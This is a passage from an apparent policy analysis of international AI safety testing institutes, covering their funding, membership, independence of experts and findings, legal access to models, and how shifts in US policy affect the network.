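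National funding is also less steady than it looks. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the British institute in October 2026, about US$161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money would double the institute's current spending if spread over two years, and increase it by about half if spread over four.

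The American bill would authorise money for six years, one more than Wyckoff recommended. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress must still provide the money each year. Assessed dues would give more protection against cuts, but a large contributor can threaten to leave, as the United States has done at UNESCO, and members who must all approve the budget may keep it low. For a testing body, the best available protection may be several institutes with separate budgets, so that a cut in one country does not stop all the work.

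### Few members or many

Ten members can agree on a technical method more easily than 193 can. The Global Partnership's larger membership helped diplomacy but did little to increase the use of its projects.

Selecting a few members also determines whose concerns get attention. Across their 15 cases, Guey and colleagues found that bodies that screened members by shared values leaned towards rights and safety, while those open to all more readily emphasised development and sovereignty. They describe China's approach as a bet that many states will prefer an organisation whose only membership requirement is sovereignty. They classed the institutes' network as values-gated and placed it near the narrow end of their scale, below the Global Partnership.

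The network can reach outsiders to some extent by publishing its guidance, since a tester in Brazil or Vietnam can follow it without being a member. But people who only read the guidance have no part in choosing what it covers. In 2025 the members tested models in ten languages. A wider group might have chosen other languages, or worried more about whether AI works on cheap phones than about whether it can help a hacker.

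China's absence is a larger gap. Chinese companies build some of the world's leading models, and a common test is less useful if Chinese institutes have no say in it. Yet inviting China could slow the work or make members more cautious about sharing results, especially on cyber attacks and weapons. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, so a group can include it in discussions while keeping sensitive tests among fewer governments.

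Wasil and colleagues describe a way to combine wide membership with influence for the countries that matter most. The IAEA has 178 member states but a board of 35. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 with regional balance in mind. An AI organisation could reserve seats similarly, although governments would have to agree on what makes a country advanced in AI, and the answer could change within a few years.

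### Who appoints the experts and approves the findings

The Global Partnership's experts controlled their reports until the merger gave every member government a veto. At UNESCO, experts wrote the draft and governments negotiated the final text.

Bengio's writers have much the same freedom as the partnership's old experts. They also have the advantage that each edition has come out just before ministers met to discuss AI, but no government has promised to act on the findings. The UN panel has a closer tie to governments, which appoint its members and will discuss its summary at the Global Dialogue. That tie gives officials a reason to read the summary, but it also brings politics into the choice of scientists. Ho and colleagues had named political pressure as a main difficulty for such a commission, and the American vote against the UN appointments supports their concern.

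Test results raise a different problem, because the people who produce them may work for the government that decides whether to publish them. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the American institute to stop publishing its findings on leading models. By August, members of Congress were asking why. The institute still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft advice for measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

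There can be good reasons to withhold results, since a detailed account of how a model helped testers find a software flaw could also help criminals. In its paper for the network, Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method while withholding sensitive material, such as questions about weapons and successful ways around a model's safeguards. The public would still learn that a test took place and broadly how it went. The American institute's reported instructions on what to withhold were much broader.

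Outside evaluators face pressure from companies rather than ministers. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked the developers of the most advanced models to let independent testers work inside the companies, with full control over what they write. They also wanted evaluators to refuse any payment that depended on their findings, and each company to admit several organisations and let them disagree in public.

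These conditions would also suit an international body. If two institutes tested the same model and published separate conclusions, one government could not easily suppress an unwelcome result. But companies would have to grant access twice and protect their secrets in two places.

### Legal access to models

The Global Partnership's social media project stalled because the experts could not make a company open its systems. Testing advanced AI models raises the same problem, since outsiders cannot examine an unreleased model without the developer's help.

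Britain's institute has tested the most powerful models before release since Bletchley, with the companies' consent. The American arrangement is also voluntary. In August 2026 the White House finished a framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. Outsiders therefore cannot judge what the companies agreed to.

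The European Union has gone further than its partners in the network. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information from the developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Under the accompanying code of practice, companies' safety tests should be reproducible and their results should hold outside the laboratory. The EU can enforce these rules only on companies that sell in Europe, but most of the leading ones do.

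Compulsory access may make companies less open. A company that fears a fine may give inspectors only what the law requires, when it might have shown testers it trusted a problem it did not understand. Inspections can also expose commercial information. Wasil and colleagues report that this was partly why the United States rejected a proposal for checking compliance with the biological weapons treaty.

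Voluntary access is least reliable when testers need it most, because a company with an alarming result or a rival about to release a model has strong reason to delay. For now, national law is a more realistic remedy than an international body, which would need a treaty to enter a company's offices. A network of institutes could share what its members learn under their own laws, where those laws allow it.

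Even full access does not ensure a useful answer, which is the concern behind Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Testers may have too little time, ask the wrong question or use a test the model has already seen. The network's guidance helps because an institute that can explain its method can better tell a company what else it needs.

### When a key government changes course

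The defence partnership and the Trade and Technology Council both depended on the United States, and both have gone quiet. The network of safety institutes has so far survived a much more visible change in US policy. The United States led the network's founding under President Biden. Under President Trump, it renamed its own institute and changed the institute's task, but it hosted the network's San Diego meeting and remains a member.

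The network's structure probably helped, because Britain could take over coordination without finding a new host or rewriting a treaty, and every other institute kept its own staff. The structure also makes it hard to hold a member to the original purpose. In February 2026 the American institute described its aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting "American values" and countering authoritarian influence. The members' first guide supports trust in AI and its wider adoption, and covers dangerous models less than the network's old name would suggest.

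It is hard to tell whether Washington pushed the others in this direction. Britain had already changed the name and focus of its institute, and guidance on basic testing was a sensible place to start. Still, a group that survives by choosing subjects every member can accept may end up doing less than its founders intended. The other nine could run joint tests of dangerous abilities without the United States, but they would lack the government with the closest relationship to most of the leading companies.

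The latest changes in Washington affect the institute's independence as well as its priorities. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that officials had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or bury findings that displeased the industry. Others thought the change could bring the institute more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but other governments will find it harder to trust the institute's results while it does not publish them.

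Putting the institute into law would offer some protection, because a later president could not abolish it without Congress. The House bill would do this and give the institute a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A president could still leave the director's post empty or keep reports secret, unless the law prevented this.

A treaty would not stop a government from changing course either. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, and Russia suspended its participation in the New START arms treaty in 2023. Wasil and colleagues note that IAEA inspections in Iran continued after the American withdrawal, even as Iran reduced its compliance. Binding rules can keep an agreement partly working among the remaining members. They work less well between two parties, because neither can carry on alone.

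### Permanent, temporary or loose

Wyckoff, who favours a loose network over a single AI agency, argues that the institutions around the G7 and the summits act as a kind of shared secretariat and keep the work going when the leadership changes. Members of such a network can also try different approaches. In the safety institutes' network, for example, Singapore can test AI products and France can study how to use limited resources without needing each other's permission.

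A loose network also makes it easy for members to leave difficult jobs to each other. No member is responsible for warning the world that a model is too dangerous to release, and none could make the others act on such a warning. Ho and colleagues' proposed governance organisation is meant to fill this gap, but governments would first have to accept common standards.

Temporary bodies have a stronger record than their reputation suggests. The OECD's first expert group and UNESCO's drafting committee each did one job and ended, so governments did not have to keep paying them and nobody had to invent new work to justify their existence. Bengio's report could continue in this way, with governments commissioning each edition separately and stopping if they no longer found it useful. The same method would suit a technical guide or a study of a particular risk.

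Testing needs more continuity. Developers release new models every few months, and an institute has to compare them with earlier ones using the same methods. Its staff also need security clearances, private sets of test questions and working relationships with companies, which all take time to acquire. An institute that closed after each project would lose them. Governments can still review a permanent institute every few years, as the Council of Europe does by giving its committees two-year mandates. The review has to come early enough to settle the next budget before staff start looking for other jobs, which the Global Partnership's members failed to do with their hosting agreement.
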